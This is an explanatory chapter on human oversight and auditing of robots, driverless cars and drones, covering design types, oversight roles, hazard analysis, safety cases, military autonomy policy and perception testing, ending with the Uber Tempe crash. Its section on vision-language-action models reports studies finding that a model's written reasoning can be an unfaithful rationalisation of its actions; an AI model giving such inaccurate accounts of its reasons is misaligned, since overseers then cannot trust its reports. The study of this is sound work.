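# Human oversight and auditing of AI systems that perceive and act

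## How these systems work and what overseeing them involves

Driverless cars, delivery robots, warehouse machines and drones all repeatedly measure their surroundings, estimate what is where, choose a movement and make it. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt et al., 2026), which grew out of a panel of automotive and robotics engineers, uses the term "embodied AI" for AI that perceives, decides and acts through a physical device. *Physical AI* (2026), from a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, uses "physical AI" and emphasizes the continuous feedback between machine and world. Both terms describe a *perception-action system*, an AI system that repeatedly senses its surroundings, chooses an action based on what it senses, and carries it out. The part that turns observations into actions is called the *policy* and is now often a neural network.

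People oversee such a system to keep its behaviour acceptable. They set limits on it, watch it, check what it detected and why it moved, stop it when necessary, and investigate when something goes wrong. Mistakes can injure people directly. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, point out that these machines can do immediate physical damage more easily than purely virtual AI can, and that it is often unclear who is liable afterwards.

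### One robot, one turn of the loop

A hypothetical delivery robot, a knee-high box on wheels, carries lunches from a restaurant to nearby offices. It has cameras, counters on its wheels, and a lidar, which fires laser pulses and times their echoes to measure distance. Several times a second, it goes through four stages.

The system first collects sensor data, such as images, a cloud of points where laser pulses bounced off something, and a count of wheel turns. A person can replay this data and check simple things, such as whether the lens was dirty or whether any pulse came back from where an obstacle stood.

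The robot uses these readings to estimate the state of the world: its own position, a list of objects with their speeds, and a map that divides the surrounding space into small cubes and marks each one occupied or free. An inspector can lay the map over the video and look for things that appear in only one of them. The planning software then generates candidate paths, scores them for progress and clearance, and picks one. The useful records at this stage are the rejected paths, their scores, and the objects that affected the scores. Finally, the robot acts, and an inspector can compare the commanded speed with the speed the wheels reached. The sensors then take new readings from the robot's new position, so an early mistake changes what the robot measures afterwards.

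Software agents that read a screen and click run the same loop, with screenshots instead of camera frames and mouse clicks instead of wheel commands. They can also do irreversible damage, by deleting files or sending money. But a person can usually suspend such an agent between two clicks and think for an hour. A person can't do that with a robot halfway across a road. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that in physical AI there is "no click reboot or reload or refresh". The subject here is physical systems, which have that time limit.

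### What three designs expose

The four stages above describe a *modular* design, in which separate programs handle perception, prediction, planning and control, and each passes a readable output to the next. This makes faults easy to locate. Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said his company had worked this way because it was "so much easier to debug", according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Tesla later dropped the approach because, he said, human values proved very hard to write into code. Errors also accumulate from one module to the next, as *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) notes, and hand-built interfaces often fail in rare situations, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025). An object list passed between modules, for example, can include only the kinds of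 object its designers anticipated.

An *end-to-end* design replaces the chain with one network, which engineers train to go from raw sensor data to a path or a steering command. Axios reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are all moving toward this design. An inspector can still see the input and the output, but the network between them consists of millions of unlabeled numbers, and *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* concedes that networks of this sort offer "no principled mechanism" for inspecting their reasoning. Even a network that predicts the future may do so in a form people can't read. The driving model in *AutoE2E* (2026), for example, learns to forecast upcoming camera features in its own internal code and, by design, without language. An inspector can, however, make use of the model's lack of random sampling, which means the same recording should produce the same path every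 time. Li and colleagues conclude that end-to-end systems need more testing after development because people can read less of them.

Many real designs fall between these two, and *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a family of them. Waymo's system is also a mixture. The company told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet its safety bar, though it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the parts of its model exchange learned numerical codes but also produce readable objects and road elements, and a separate onboard layer checks each path the model proposes. The readable output helps an overseer, but the path probably also depends on the learned codes passed along with it.

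A *vision-language-action model* takes images and a language instruction and outputs movements. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides it into a perception module, a "brain" (usually a model already trained on pictures and text from the internet) and an action module. The model also receives readings from the robot's joints and grippers. Some of these models write a *reasoning trace*, a text about the scene and the intended action, before they act. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) studies a driving version in which the trace has a fixed order: a description of the scene, a justification, a named manoeuvre such as "yield", and then the path.

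Anyone can read such a trace, which is why the *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* survey calls these models more interpretable. But the trace is itself an output of the network. The model computes the path from both the trace and the camera images, so the images can influence the path directly, not only through the trace. Foutter and colleagues show that, as a result, even a perfectly consistent trace can be a rationalisation of a path the model reached some other way.

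### Three gaps at a glass door

Suppose the delivery robot reaches an office building whose entrance is a closed glass door. It can fail there in three ways, and an overseer who confuses them will fix the wrong thing.

The *detection gap* is the difference between what is in the world and what the system detects. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *GlassGuard* that a lidar's laser light may pass straight through glass, so the barrier never enters the robot's map. The map then shows a free path where the glass stands. Lidar does detect glass at close range and nearly head-on, according to *Enhancing Glass Surface Reconstruction via Depth Prior for Robot Navigation* (2026), but that may be too late. In an invented example, a robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second gets its first usable echo one metre from a glass door. If its computer needs 0.3 seconds to react, the robot covers 0.45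 metres before it starts braking. It needs another 0.75 metres to stop at a deceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared, but only 0.55 remain, so it hits the glass at nearly 0.8 metres per second. *Active Contact Engagement for Aerial Navigation in Unknown Environments with Glass* (2025) reports a real test in which a drone's standard navigation system left a hole in its map where a glass door stood and planned a path through it. The researchers did not let the drone fly that path.

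A map can also show walls that are not there, which makes a robot stop in front of them. Guo and colleagues require a map to mark every cube that contains glass as occupied and every cube that contains no surface as free. Their own method covered 82 per cent of the glass in nine building-scale scenes, so it still missed nearly a fifth. The older methods they tried on the same camera input covered at most 61 per cent.

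If the robot also has a camera program that recognises glass, it can still drive into the door. The program outlines the door correctly, and a supervisor's screen shows a box labelled "glass door". But the planner reads only the lidar map, and no one has built the step that turns an outline in a flat picture into a surface at a known distance, which Guo and colleagues report is the hard step. The *use gap* is the difference between what the system detects and what the policy uses to choose an action. In a modular robot, an engineer can find this gap by following the data from one program to the next. An end-to-end network has no such connection to follow, so a researcher may show that its internal values carry information about the door and still not know whether the robot's path depends on that information. The way to find out is to change the door and see whether the path changes.

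The third robot runs a vision-language-action model. It stops at the door and writes, "Closed glass door ahead, stopping." This trace is *grounded*, meaning that it matches what is in the scene. But suppose the model stopped because a receptionist was standing behind the glass. When the lobby is empty, it may write the same words and keep moving. Even the first trace was not *faithful*, because it did not reflect the process that produced the action. The *explanation gap* is the difference between what the policy uses and what the system or its makers say about it. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) reports that the driving model Alpamayo-1.5 went to the side stated in its trace in only 71 of 155 scenes. A company spokesman who says that the robot "understands doors" can create the same gap even if the robot produces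 no trace.

When a delivery robot crashes into glass, footage of the impact cannot settle whether the robot missed the pane (a detection gap) or detected it and drove on (a use gap). Determining which happened requires the robot's own records. Chicago had two such crashes in March 2026. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* recounts that a Serve Robotics machine went through the glass of a bus shelter and that a Coco Robotics machine hit another shelter within days. Serve told ABC7 Chicago, in *Video shows delivery robot crash into CTA bus shelter in West Town* (2026), that nobody was hurt and that it was reviewing the incident.

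### The people and their powers

Overseers inspect, audit and override AI systems. *Inspection* is looking at a system's records, parts or live signals to find out what it is doing or did. An *audit* is a more formal, systematic examination against stated criteria, by someone independent enough of the makers to report an unwelcome result. An *override* is any human action that replaces, changes or stops what the system is doing.

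Whether a person can override a system in time depends on their role in its action. People describe this role as being "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, but they use the terms loosely. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) makes the first two precise by considering what happens if the human does nothing. If a delivery robot waits at a kerb until a remote worker taps "go", she is *in the loop*, because the robot cannot cross without her approval. If the robot crosses unless she presses "stop", she is *on the loop*. Her screen might look much the same in both cases, but only the second robot would cross if she fell asleep.

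Baum and Laux also distinguish three times when a person on the loop can act: during the action, by intervening; afterwards, by reviewing logs and changing future behaviour; and in advance, by setting the bounds within which the system may act. One person can hold several positions at once. In their example, a car needs its driver's confirmation to change lanes, chooses its route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could intervene, so people can control the braking only through its settings. The robot at the glass door is similar to the emergency braking, because less than 0.8 seconds pass between the first echo and the impact.

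"Out of the loop" has two meanings. In ordinary use, it means that no person can affect the action while it happens. Researchers who study how people work with machines use it to describe a supervisor who still has the controls but has lost track of what the system is doing, a usage that *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) traces through the literature on automation. A supervisor who approves every request without reading it is formally in the loop but out of it in this second sense. Baum and Laux accordingly treat a formal place in the loop as insufficient. They read the human oversight requirement in the European Union's AI Act as also calling for a person who is prepared and able to intervene.

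Five kinds of people oversee these systems. The *operator on the spot*, such as a safety driver or a shop worker beside the robot, sees the door directly and can physically intervene. The *remote assistant* gives information or advice from a distance while the robot drives itself. If she steers it herself, that is called remote driving. She sees only what the sensors send, and a camera pointed at a glass pane mostly records the scene behind it, so she may miss the glass for much the same reason as the robot. The developer's *safety staff* can see the most, including the inside of the software, and can change a whole fleet overnight, but they work mainly before and after the event. An *outside auditor* depends on the access that the developer or the law grants, and can report findings but cannot stop the machine. The *regulator* acts on the company by setting conditions, demanding records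 or withdrawing permission to operate.

Overseers also differ in what they know. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) observes that the job usually goes either to experts in the field where the system is used or to people trained in how AI fails. The glass door case requires both the shop worker's knowledge of the pavement and the safety engineer's knowledge of the network.

### What automation leaves to people

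*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a psychologist's paper on process plants and aircraft, describes a problem that applies to human oversight of automated systems in general. A designer who considers human operators unreliable automates whatever he can. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, whether or not people are good at them. Those tasks are watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

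Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced plant operator brings a process smoothly to a new level, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing back and forth. Bainbridge argues that an expert who has only watched for long enough may have become a beginner again, and he takes the controls when something is already wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. He also needs to know what the process is currently doing. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes early to find out. A remote assistant who receives a sudden call from one robot in a large fleet does not have that time.

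Monitoring is no easier, because even motivated people cannot watch a quiet display effectively for more than about half an hour. Designers therefore add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Bainbridge's deepest objection is that if a computer has the job because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, a person cannot check its decisions as they happen. The person can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable, and she asks what the basis for that judgment would be.

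Her argument rests largely on reasoning, with support from scattered studies, and its force depends on the consequences of stopping the system. Where shutting down is simple and the consequences are minor, she recommends that the machine do it automatically. A delivery robot mostly meets that condition on a wide pavement, but not in the middle of a road. A car at motorway speed is closer to her example of an aircraft, which a person or an automatic system must keep stable. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wants a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot supply one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thinks they should not build the plant.

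Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand. Today's safety drivers learned on ordinary cars, but their successors may not have. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) extends this worry to software agents and argues that supervising them erodes the abilities it requires. The remedy is practice, but Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the most spending on training. If a company's robots call for help once a month, the people who assist them will have almost no experience of helping, and training them will look like a waste of money in the company's accounts.

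## Deciding what the system may do and where a person must have control

Designers can follow Bainbridge's advice to give fast failures to automatic protection only if they know beforehand which failures are fast, so they have to work that out early. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts setting operating boundaries and safety constraints in the research and design stage, before anyone collects data or trains a model, because an early error changes the inputs to every later stage.

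### Writing down where the system may work

An *operational design domain* is the stated set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. The term comes from SAE J3016, a standard on driving automation. A later standard, ISO 34503, sorts the conditions into scenery (road types, junctions), environment (weather, light, radio coverage) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle's own speed).

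A company might write that the delivery robot may operate only on pavements at least 1.5 metres wide in six named blocks, on slopes up to 8 per cent, in rain up to 2 millimetres an hour and at speeds up to 1.5 metres per second, and may cross roads only at signals. A figure for rain is better than "light rain" because people can disagree about what counts as light and software can't check it. For each condition that can change during a trip, the company also specifies which measurement detects the change and what the robot does next, such as moving to the edge of the pavement and stopping. If the robot can't measure rain, only a dispatcher who reads the forecast can apply the rain limit. The company also needs to check combinations of conditions, because a wet pavement and a low sun may each be acceptable but together can produce glare that hides the kerb.

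Some hazards are too common to exclude from a system's operating domain. A robotaxi company could keep its cars away from schools at eight in the morning, but American school buses stop on ordinary residential streets, and excluding those streets would leave little area to serve. The cars therefore have to be able to handle school buses.

### Finding the ways control can go wrong

The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a four-step method that she and John Thomas describe in their *STPA Handbook* (2018). STPA treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when no part breaks.

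The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, which are the system states that can lead to those losses. Here the loss is an injured child, and the hazard is a car moving past a school bus while children may be crossing. American states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, with varying exceptions for divided roads. Next the analysts draw the control structure, in which the planning software commands the brakes and motor, the sensors send measurements back, a remote assistant receives video and returns advice, and the operations team sets rules for the fleet. Every controller, human or software, acts on a model of the situation that may be wrong.

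In the third step the analysts take each command and look for four ways in which it can be unsafe. For the command "stop and stay stopped", these are:

- The planner never gives the command, and the car drives past the bus.
- The planner gives it where it does harm, for instance by braking hard for an empty parked bus with a lorry close behind.
- The planner gives it too late, and the car comes to rest where the children cross.
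- The planner ends it too soon, and the car moves off with the stop arm still out.

Commands that look cautious, such as pulling over, need the same treatment. Yang and colleagues cite a robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street. Its perception software had misclassified the situation, and its planner began to pull over when it should have stayed still.

The last step is to look for causes. Suppose the car stops for the bus and then leaves too soon. The camera may have caught the lamps between flashes, so the software registered them as off, or a van may have hidden the arm. Both are detection gaps. There may instead have been a use gap, in which the software identified the bus and its signals correctly but the planner steered around it as it would any parked vehicle. Or the remote assistant may have looked at a cropped image and answered that the bus was not loading.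 Waymo cars did drive past stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, in 2025.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) produces long lists of unsafe control actions and loss scenarios without estimating their probabilities, so the analysts still have to decide which entries matter most. The results also depend on the control structure they draw. If they leave out the remote assistant, they will not find her mistakes.

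In nearly all of these scenarios, every component works as its engineers intended. The older car-safety standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a dead sensor or a corrupted memory chip. ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise without a fault, either because the design is inadequate for the situation or because someone misuses the system in a foreseeable way. Engineers who follow it look for *triggering conditions*, the circumstances that expose a weakness, such as a low sun directly behind the bus's lamps.

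The standard divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. Engineers reduce the known hazardous scenarios by improving the design or narrowing the operational design domain. Before they can reduce the unknown ones, they have to find them through simulation, road driving and deliberate attempts to confuse the system. No procedure can prove that they have found them all, so the standard calls for evidence that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

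### From the bus to a requirement someone can test

"The car must not pass a school bus that is loading" is a sensible constraint, but a tester cannot apply it without knowing what counts as loading and how far away the car must stop. A usable version, with invented figures, might read:

> On an undivided road with a 40 km/h limit, the car stops at least 6 metres short of any school bus ahead, facing either way, that shows flashing red lights or an extended stop arm visible from 80 metres. It stays there until the lights have been off and the arm folded for 2 seconds and nobody is crossing. Remote instructions cannot shorten the wait.

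The parts of the requirement address entries in the analysis. The 6-metre distance addresses stopping too late, the 2 seconds address a camera that catches the lamps between flashes, and the last sentence addresses a mistaken assistant. Writing out the requirement also reveals a missing case. If the lights turn red when the car is 15 metres away, it may be unable to stop in time. Most school buses flash amber before red, so the requirement needs another line that makes the car slow down on amber enough to stop if the lights turn red.

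The last sentence means that if a bus breaks down with its lights stuck on, the car will wait behind it until somebody arrives in person. A company that finds this unacceptable can let an assistant release the car, but then it has to show that assistants rarely release it wrongly.

To test the requirement, engineers drive the car towards a school bus with its signals on, then repeat the run with the signals off. A car that stops both times may be stopping for any large stationary vehicle, and it could fail to stop for the signals if its planner finds room to pass. The engineers repeat both runs with the bus facing the car, with the stop arm partly hidden and with the sun low.

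### Dividing control by time

Whether a person can be the safeguard against a hazard depends on two durations. The first is the time left, counted from the moment a warning could reach the person to the last moment at which a protective action still works. That last moment comes before the impact, since a car needs distance to brake. The second is the time the person needs to notice the warning, decide and act, plus any delay in the connection. A person can be the safeguard only if

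time left > time to notice + time to decide + time to act + transmission delay.

The right-hand side should describe a slow response, perhaps the slowest in twenty, because if it used the average, many calls would be answered too late. If the inequality fails, the machine has to protect people automatically, and if even that is too slow, engineers have to change the situation itself. The table applies this rule to four hazards, using illustrative figures.

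| Hazard | Time left | Time a remote person needs | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot nears a glass door at 1.5 m/s and gets its first echo at 1 m | 0.2 s | 10 s | Automatic protection, at a lower speed |
| Car approaches a stopped school bus at 40 km/h, signals visible at 80 m | 4 s | 10 s | Automatic stop |
| Car has stopped at the bus and cannot tell whether the signals are off | No fixed limit while it stands still | 10 s | A person can advise; software keeps the brakes on meanwhile |
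| Drone's battery runs low in flight | 240 s | 60 s | A person chooses where to land; the drone lands itself if no answer comes |

Neither the computer nor a person can react to the glass door in time, because even the computer's 0.3-second reaction takes longer than the time left. Slowing to 1.3 metres per second would let the system stop just short of the glass. In the second row, a safety driver in the seat who responded within two seconds would be fast enough, but a driverless car has none.

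The bus appears twice because the car stops automatically, which turns a four-second decision into one that can wait. This works only where standing still is safe. A robot that stops halfway across a road to ask for help needs an answer before the traffic lights change.

### The safety case

After doing all this, a company still has to persuade someone, including itself, that the result is safe enough. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The main claim might be that the car is acceptably safe without a driver in a given district. Narrower claims support it, such as the claim that the car does not pass stopped school buses. Each claim needs an argument for why the evidence supports it. For the school bus claim, the argument might be that the requirement covers every unsafe command the analysts found and that the tests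 sample the conditions in which the car will meet buses. The evidence is the hazard analysis, the test results and the records from the road.

The document should also record the doubts, which safety engineers call *defeaters*. A defeater can challenge the claim, the evidence or the argument. A recording of the car driving past a loading bus contradicts the claim. Testing with only one make of bus casts doubt on the evidence. The argument can be doubtful even when every test succeeds. If the car completes 300 independent trials without a failure, that result is still compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate of about 1 per cent. At that rate, a fleet that meets 1,000 stopped buses a day could illegally pass ten of them daily. Whoever writes the case either answers each doubt with new evidence, narrows the claim, or leaves the doubt open and names the person who accepted the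 remaining risk.

Without that discipline, people preparing a safety case can end up just collecting support for a decision already made. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan, which killed 14 people, found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. Outside review is one protection against this, and a written list of doubts gives the reviewers somewhere to start.

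### Meaningful human control

The time rule assigns many decisions to machines. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argue in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) that people can still control a car that brakes by itself if two conditions hold. They took the phrase "meaningful human control" from the debate over autonomous weapons and based their account on a philosophical theory of when people are responsible for their actions.

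The first condition, *tracking*, requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The system includes the operators and the organisation as well as the machine. People want cars to stop at school buses because children may run into the road. A car that stops only because the vehicle in front stopped is not tracking that reason, and it will drive past the bus when there is no vehicle in front. The paired test with the signals on and off is therefore also a partial test of tracking.

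*Tracing*, the second condition, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others can rightly hold her responsible for those effects. Suppose an assistant taps "no" in response to a prompt about whether a bus is loading, without knowing that her answer permits the car to go. The engineer who wrote that rule has never seen what the assistants see. Both contributed to the car's movement, but neither understood it well enough, so tracing fails even though a human was formally in the loop.

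Automatic braking can satisfy both the tracking and tracing conditions without a person operating the brake. Giving a tired supervisor a stop button may not satisfy either one. The main objection is that the account leaves much unspecified. Tracking requires a ranking of the reasons of everyone involved, such as a passenger late for work, a child's parents and the company, but the definition does not supply one. Tracing has a different weakness, because one well-informed engineer could satisfy it on paper for a fleet of thousands. It is also hard to say how much understanding of an end-to-end network is enough.

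### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The US Defense Department uses another standard for weapons, set out in Directive 3000.09, which was first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that, contrary to a number of news reports, the directive does not ban weapons that choose and attack targets on their own. A 2018 US government paper explained that the appropriate level varies with the weapon, the setting and the function. A commander can also exercise judgment without manual control, by deciding when, where and why to use a weapon that then picks its own targets.

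Much of the directive resembles the methods above. If a weapon cannot complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or ask for further input. This amounts to an operational design domain with a rule for leaving it. Testers must try the weapon against adversaries who adapt. Senior officials must approve covered weapons before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive this review for urgent military need. The directive exempts from the review certain supervised weapons that defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, when a person may not have time to approve each shot.

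The wording is now under revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. It is unclear whether the department met the 3 September deadline. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that he was concerned about a rapid update, and asked what would offset the risks if it shortened testing or curtailed human judgment. A law firm's summary, Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*, says the update could change American policy radically. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the Biden-era policies, told Breaking Defense that he saw more continuity than change.

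NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an expected shift in unpublished targeting doctrine from April 2026. Humans would go from initiating actions (in the loop) to monitoring actions that AI initiates (on the loop). A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. The department also wants large numbers of unmanned weapons, and Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a command dedicated to them is due to begin operating by October 2027.

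Critics' main objection is that nobody can fail a standard whose central word is undefined. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has disclosed little about how it applies the review to particular weapons, so outsiders can't infer a definition from practice either. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions because people do not agree on what an autonomous weapon is. Defenders of the vague wording argue that a missile interceptor at sea and a ground robot in a crowded street should not have the same rule, but that is a good reason to write several thresholds rather than none.

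Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a case that tests both standards. In Afghanistan in 2009, his snipers, his machine-gun team and radio intercepts all pointed to an enemy position, and he authorised his platoon to fire. It was the wrong position, and two American Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. The case therefore met the tracing standard, and human judgment was fully present, but it failed the tracking standard because the decision did not respond to who was actually there. Ramos concludes that software should point out contradictions in such evidence while a person keeps the decision to kill, at least in close ground combat. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. His case supports using software to find contradictions better than it supports leaving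 the decision to a person, because it shows that a person with good information can be wrong but not whether a machine would have done worse.

Meaningful human control gives an auditor more to look for than the directive does, though the directive requires more paperwork, which named officials must sign. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and add duties that someone can check. These include giving operators monitoring data and the means to intervene or stop the weapon, and keeping records of how it selected targets. The article also notes that the office that would oversee the testing faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

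Current practice does not meet even milder guidance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a congressional watchdog's survey of officials on ten military AI projects, some of them at an early stage. The Pentagon's separate guidelines on responsible AI encourage real-time monitoring, but three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment.

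## Testing what the system perceives

A car can obey the rule about school buses only if its software recognises the flashing lights and the stop arm. A perception test measures how often the software recognises them and in which conditions it fails. Testers run recorded or staged scenes through the software and compare its output with what was actually in the scene.

### Choosing what to test

Testers start with the action the car should take and work back to what its software must perceive. To stop correctly for a school bus, the software must detect where the bus is, whether its red lights are flashing, whether its stop arm is out and whether anybody is crossing. Each needs its own score, because the software can find every bus and still misread the lights on many of them.

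The action also determines how early the software must recognise the lights. At 40 km/h, a car that brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, takes 31 metres to stop. To stop 6 metres short of the bus, it must start braking 37 metres away. If the software recognises the lights at 60 metres instead of 80, the car can still brake just as gently. If it recognises them at 20 metres, the car has to brake more than twice as hard, and at 10 metres it can no longer keep the 6-metre distance.

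Next, the testers divide the scenes by distance, viewing angle, light, weather and how much of the bus is hidden. Four distances, four angles and three levels of each of the others make 432 combinations. Running the safety case's 300 trials for each one would take 129,600 approaches to a bus, which is more than testers can stage. They concentrate on the combinations that worried the hazard analysts, such as a low sun directly behind the lamps, and cover others with simulation or with footage to which they have added rain or fog. Those results are reliable only to the extent that the artificial conditions resemble real ones.

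Somebody also has to establish what was in each scene, usually by labelling the recordings by hand. The labels need to be based on a source other than the sensor under test. A person who labels a scene from the robot's own lidar data will leave out a glass door that the lidar didn't detect, and the test will count the robot's miss as correct.

### Counting the errors

A *miss* is an object that the software failed to report. A *false detection* is a report of something that was not there. Engineers can trade one for the other by choosing how high the software's confidence score for a possible object must be before the planner treats it as real. If they lower this threshold, the car misses fewer people but brakes more often for shadows, and the driver behind may run into it. A miss rate therefore means little without the false detection rate at the same threshold.

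*Tracking continuity* is the software's ability to treat an object as the same object from one moment to the next. Without it, the planner can't work out the object's speed and direction from successive positions. Testers count how often a track breaks off and how often an object gets a new identity or label, and they measure the longest gap.

*Calibration* is the match between confidence and accuracy. If the software reports "signals off" a thousand times with 95 per cent confidence, about 950 of those reports should be right. If only 850 are right, a car that moves off at 95 per cent confidence is taking three times the risk its engineers intended. The usual summary figure sorts reports into groups by confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the group's size:

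expected calibration error = Σ (reports in group ÷ all reports) × |accuracy − average confidence|

A model whose confidence is well calibrated in clear weather may be poorly calibrated in fog. In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) tested five models on four sets of questions about driving scenes. Degraded images changed both the models' accuracy and the reliability of their confidence, and the changes differed across models and question sets.

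Average accuracy can hide the failure that matters most. Suppose a test contains 10,000 images of stopped school buses, 9,800 in ordinary daylight and 200 with the sun behind the lamps. The software misses 49 of the first group and 80 of the second, so it is 98.7 per cent accurate overall but misses 40 per cent of the second group. An update then cuts the misses in the first group to 10 and raises those in the second to 100. Overall accuracy rises to 98.9 per cent, although the software now misses half of the buses in the dangerous condition.

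Testers can correct for this by weighting each error by its effect on the action. They insert the error into a recorded scene, run the planner with and without it, and compare the two paths. Losing sight of a parked car across the road for a second usually doesn't change the path. If the software stops detecting the bus's lights for half a second just as the car should start braking, the car travels another 5.6 metres, which is nearly all of the 6-metre margin. The weights depend on the planner, so engineers have to recalculate them when they change the planner, even if the perception software stays the same.

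All of these tests sample conditions that arise by accident, but people can also mislead perception software deliberately by altering the appearance of objects.

### Ten frames of the same bus

A 1 per cent miss rate sounds harmless because a car's camera photographs a bus many times as the car approaches. If the misses in ten successive frames were independent, the chance of missing the bus in all ten would be 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰.

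When the software misses an object, the cause is often still there in the next frame. A bus with an unusual paint scheme looks just as unusual a tenth of a second later. If the software misses the same 1 per cent of buses in every frame, the chance of missing a bus ten times in a row is still 1 per cent.

Both programs miss 1 per cent of frames, so they get the same score on a test of single frames. Even a few persistent misses can make the first calculation badly wrong. Suppose the software always misses one bus in a thousand and misses the others at random in 0.9 per cent of frames. Its miss rate per frame is still about 1 per cent, but the chance of ten misses in a row is about one in a thousand.

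Testers should therefore count whole approaches and report the share in which the software recognised the signals by 37 metres and continued to recognise them afterwards, because 300 frames of one bus are much closer to one trial than to 300. Failures of different sensors may also be related. Two sensors that each miss 1 per cent of objects will both miss the same object one time in 10,000 only if they fail independently, and a glass door can defeat both a lidar and a camera.

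### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 72 km/h with an operator in the driver's seat. The road was dry and the street lights were on. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the car's data, and its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how the software perceived her.

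| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
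| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected her early, and the software tracked her until the impact. But whenever the software changed her label, it treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier positions, so it had no record of her movement across the road.

The labelling errors also caused prediction errors, because the software used the labels to predict where things would go. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane and that an unknown object would stay put. It could predict that someone would cross the road away from a crosswalk only if it consistently labelled them a pedestrian, and it never gave her that label. Mistaking a woman with a bicycle for a cyclist led it to predict that she would ride past in the next lane, though the same mistake might look minor in a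 table of results.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, Uber's software planned to steer around the pedestrian. By 1.2 seconds that plan no longer worked, and avoiding her would have required braking harder than the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared. The system then withheld braking for one second, a delay Uber's engineers had added because they feared that false detections would make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when it began.

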